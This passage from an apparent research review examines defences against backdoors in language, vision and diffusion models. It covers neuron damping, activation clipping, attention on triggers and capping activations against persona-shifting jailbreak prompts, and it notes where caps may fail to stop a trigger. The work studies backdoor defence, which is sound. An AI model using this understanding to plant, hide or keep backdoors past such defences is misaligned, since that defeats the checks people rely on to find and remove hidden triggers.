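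Li and colleagues' defence targets a small number of neurons. It first searches for a short string of tokens that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. It then compares each MLP neuron's average activation with and without the string, and selects neurons whose average rises sharply or, in some parts of the MLP, changes sign. Finally, it multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor, which weakens these neurons on every input.

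Damping about 0.1% of the neurons cut the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 2.9% across five models and four attacks. The rate was similar, at 2.5%, with the attackers' original triggers. A general pruning method left the rate at 29.9%. On tests of conversation and coding, the damped models kept about 97% of their performance.

This is the best evidence so far that a few neurons can matter greatly to a backdoor in a text-generating model, but it doesn't show that those neurons activate outside their clean range. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a neuron's activation counts as rising if its average increases by more than 1 and by more than 25%. A neuron whose average goes from 4 to 5.1 qualifies, even if it often reaches 8 on ordinary text. Damping would weaken that neuron, but capping it at its clean maximum would have no effect.

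*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) instead reports that triggered prompts produce activations outside the distribution seen on normal prompts, for a backdoor that makes the model begin its answers with "Aha". The two results can both be right, because complying with a harmful request resembles ordinary helpfulness, while an odd opening word does not. The paper's evidence comes from t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points in two dimensions. A prompt can stand apart on such a plot without any neuron exceeding its limits.

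Recent methods for removing backdoors often edit directions in the weights. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) do this for language models in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* does it for models that describe images. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so their edit has to preserve the refusal directions.

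### Attention on the trigger

An attention head gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) found heads in backdoored BERT classifiers whose weights concentrate on the trigger word when it is present. In one example, a head that normally attends to "brilliant" shifts to "entirely", the trigger word. Removing such heads improved accuracy on triggered text.

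Attention weights cannot become extreme, but concentrating them on one token could affect the activations that a head produces. A head's output is a weighted average of lists of numbers, one list per token. If the head spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens whose numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 1 if it attends to only one token. A trigger that concentrates a head's attention on itself could therefore produce larger activations even if no token has unusual numbers.

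However, heads also concentrate on single tokens in clean text. Some of the heads Lyu describes normally attend to the marker that separates passages, and others to a particular word. The resulting activations may be well within these heads' usual range. Lyu's finding is about where heads attend, so it neither supports nor contradicts the premise about neuron values.

### Neuron values in image generators

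In *BackdoorDM*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared individual neurons in diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. For each neuron, they subtracted the size of its activations on clean inputs from the size on triggered ones. They measured size as the square root of the sum of the squared activations, so the comparison ignores whether an activation is positive or negative.

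One model was mainly convolutional and generated small CIFAR-10 images. Its trigger was a grey box in the initial noise. Some neurons in its first three convolutional layers were much more active when the trigger was present, particularly at the start of generation. This is what the premise predicts, although a grey box might excite some early neurons even in a model without a backdoor.

The other model was Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with transformer layers. In the first two feed-forward layers that Lin and colleagues examined, the differences were more even across neurons, though larger ones appeared as generation went on. This fits the idea that the signal is more widely spread in transformers, but the two models also had different triggers and targets, which could also explain the contrast. Lin and colleagues plot the differences as colour intensity and do not compare them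 with each neuron's clean maximum. Their results therefore support the premise behind clipping in the convolutional model and make it less convincing in Stable Diffusion, but do not settle it in either.

### Tests of caps in transformers

None of these studies clipped neurons. UNIT and BadActs, the two papers that did, had some success. UNIT cut the attack success rate of a patch trigger on the vision transformer ViT-Base to 5.8%, and BadActs cut the average across 16 attacks on BERT to 23.9%.

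These results show that a box can stop some transformer backdoors, which would be surprising if every trigger spread its effect evenly over all the neurons. UNIT's test used a patch, the kind of trigger most likely to cause a large change in a few tokens. BadActs had more trouble with triggers that change style or syntax. However, both methods set their limits inside the range of clean activations and clip several layers, so they may also weaken a moderately spread signal a little at each layer.

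There appears to be no published test of per-neuron caps against a backdoor in text-generating models. Hu and colleagues tried the BadActs detector on two such models but did not apply its limits. The damping experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest, but it reduces the chosen neurons' activations on every input instead of trimming only high values.

Researchers have also limited activations along a direction in text-generating models to resist prompts that persuade the model to adopt a different persona and then answer harmful requests. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes tests of this method on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using a direction associated with a chat model's usual helpful character. The method keeps projections onto that direction from falling below a floor, set at the 25th percentile of the projections on a reference set. Limiting activations along the main axis on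 which the model's roles differ was less effective against these prompts and did more damage to the models' abilities. The exact direction mattered even with a known behaviour to guide the choice, and a defender facing an unknown trigger has less information for choosing one.

Per-neuron caps would have another problem in these models, because a few coordinates of the residual stream often take extreme values on clean text. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found such coordinates in 20 of 24 models, with a peak of nearly 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. A cap above that value would barely restrict a trigger that used the same coordinate.

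The neurons that Li and colleagues damped would be good candidates for testing the premise. Researchers could record each neuron's highest activation on a large body of clean text, check how often the original triggers push it above that level, and then cap it there. If the backdoor survived the caps but not the damping, the neurons would matter to the attack without having to reach abnormal values.
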